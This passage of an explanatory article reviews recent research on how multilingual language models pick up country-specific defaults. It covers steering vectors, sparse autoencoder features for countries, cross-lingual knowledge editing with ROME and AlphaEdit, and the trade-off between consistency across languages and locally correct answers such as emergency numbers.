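The vectors are also imprecise. When the prompt asked in English for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey produced the dabke, labelled in the model's output as a dance from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. An answer from the right region may be close enough for a story, but a neighbouring country's ambulance number could be useless.

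Steering lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2–4 points on MMLU and by 8–11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The vector for the United States also lowered both scores, so replacing American assumptions can't be the only cause.

### Vectors from language alone

If the language signal determined the local default, adding more of it should be enough to produce local answers. To test this, Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the model's activity on English questions from its activity on their translations, then added the resulting vector to the model's activity. When questions had two answer options, this vector raised the share of local answers in Russian from 53% to 61%, while the vector based on naming the country raised it to 79%.

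*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov et al., 2026) found even smaller effects with vectors from ordinary translated sentences. Adding these vectors to Qwen 2.5 72B raised accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points for some combinations of language and region, and lowered it for others. Random vectors of comparable size had almost no effect on average, so the language vectors had some effect, but they didn't reliably improve accuracy. The multiple-choice questions were in English and already named the country, which left little information for the language vector to add. Several countries also shared a language and therefore a vector, so the vector could not have distinguished Mexico from Ecuador.

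The language signal and the local default are therefore at least partly separate. A stronger signal for Japanese might make a model write Japanese without making it more likely to assume a question is about Japan.

### Features for countries

The vectors so far give little indication of which concepts they change. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built theirs from sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three models and measured how much each feature's activity reveals about the country:

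information = sum over activity levels a and countries c of p(a, c) × log [p(a, c) ÷ (p(a) × p(c))]

A feature that is equally active for every country scores zero. Among the informative features in Gemma 2 9B, one for olives and olive oil was especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and others represented Indian cuisine or Japanese government. To steer the model towards a country, the researchers took the average feature activity for that country, subtracted the average for the other countries and converted the result back into a direction in the residual stream.

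They also used the features to measure which countries a model defaults to. When creative writing prompts named no country, 33% of Gemma's responses were closest to the United States pattern and 27% to the United Kingdom pattern.

Two other language models compared steered responses with responses to prompts that named the country. They judged Gemma 2 9B's steered response more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. Combining steering with naming the country did better still. Steered responses also contained rarer details, so the model seems to have had local knowledge that naming the country did not bring out.

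Steering worked better for some countries than others. For Egypt, steering alone won only 5 of 25 comparisons with naming the country and lost 11. Steering the model and also naming Egypt won 13 and lost 5. The researchers suggest that the vector contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country clearly enough on its own. They also warn that strong steering can produce caricatures, which their language-model judges may have rated as authentic.

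Features for olives or Japanese government represent things associated with a country, whatever the language of the text. They are good evidence that models organise knowledge by country, but they don't show that a model has a separate Japanese-language concept of government.

### Editing a fact in one language

Steering leaves a model's parameters unchanged, while knowledge editing changes them to replace one fact permanently. If a model stored each fact once for all languages, an edit made in English should change the answer in Hindi as well. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested this in November 2026. The table shows how often the new answer became more probable than the original one after an English edit to Llama 3.1 8B:

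| Editing method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |

AlphaEdit transferred well to German but much less well to the other languages. ROME often failed even in English, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its low success rates elsewhere. The rates may also overstate success in languages where the model couldn't produce the original fact, since the new answer could already have been more probable than the original one before the edit.

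ROME treats part of a feedforward network as a memory. The activity for a subject is a key, and a matrix turns this key into a value that helps to produce the answer. The edit changes the matrix so that the English key produces a new value. A German question has a slightly different key, so only a fraction *a* of the change carries over:

error in German = change needed in German − *a* × change made in English

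The change needed in German has one part in the same direction as the English change, *b* times its size, and another part at right angles to it. Dividing everything by the size of the English change gives

error² = (*b* − *a*)² + (size of the right-angled part)²

At layer 20, the averages for German were 0.21 for *a*, 0.47 for *b* and 0.91 for the perpendicular part. This makes the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. Most of the error therefore comes from a direction that the English edit does not contain, so a stronger edit could not remove it. In Hindi, the English edit also barely carries over, with *a* at only 0.025.

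Verma and colleagues then trained the model to make its activity for translations of the same fact more similar. Making the keys more alike in this way did not reliably improve ROME's success rate. For Hindi, *a* rose from 0.025 to 0.62, but the right-angled part did not shrink and the success rate hardly changed. The rate improved for Urdu and Chinese and fell for German. Accuracy on a language-understanding test fell by 4–8 points in every language.

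*CLM-Bench* (2026) also found that Chinese and English edits point in almost independent directions, and that combining the two can update both languages. The directions could differ even if the model stored one version of the fact for both languages, because an edit has to produce a different word in each. The fact may also be stored in a different layer from the one researchers edit. The result therefore does not establish that the model stores separate Chinese and English versions of each fact. Verma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out shared representations.

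### One answer everywhere or the local one

Many attempts to make models consistent across languages bring other languages closer to English. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured how this affects answers that should differ, such as the emergency number. They tested Gemma 3 12B in six languages on academic questions with the same answer everywhere and on questions about everyday culture. They removed mentions of the country from the cultural questions, so the model had to infer it from the language.

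All four methods tested improved the average score on the academic questions and lowered it on the cultural ones. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, for instance, raised the academic score by 1.9 points and lowered the cultural score by 3.4. The models also chose American or British answers more often after training.

Han and colleagues then compared steering towards English with steering towards local answers, using a vector computed from questions that did and did not name a country. The English vector worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the local one at layer 28. Applying each at its best layer improved both kinds of answers. In the July 2026 study, the vectors that had no effect on the question about bottles worked best at layers 40 to 47 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. By those layers, a model may be choosing between answers it has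 already retrieved, which would explain why the vectors could change an answer without changing the country the model assumed.

Local steering did not fully reverse the losses from training. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge was irretrievably lost, but a single vector may not have been enough to recover it. Naming the country in the question would better test whether the retrained models still had the knowledge.

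Which answers should differ between languages depends partly on what users need. The conflict Mizumoto and colleagues describe between consistency and ordinary usage concerns the meaning of words, and no test of accuracy can settle it. A vector that made Japanese questions more likely to get answers for Japan would help someone in Osaka who needs an emergency number, but it could give a Japanese tourist in New York 119 instead of 911. Telling the model the country avoids this problem, and in Veselovsky and colleagues' tests it also produced more local answers than steering did.
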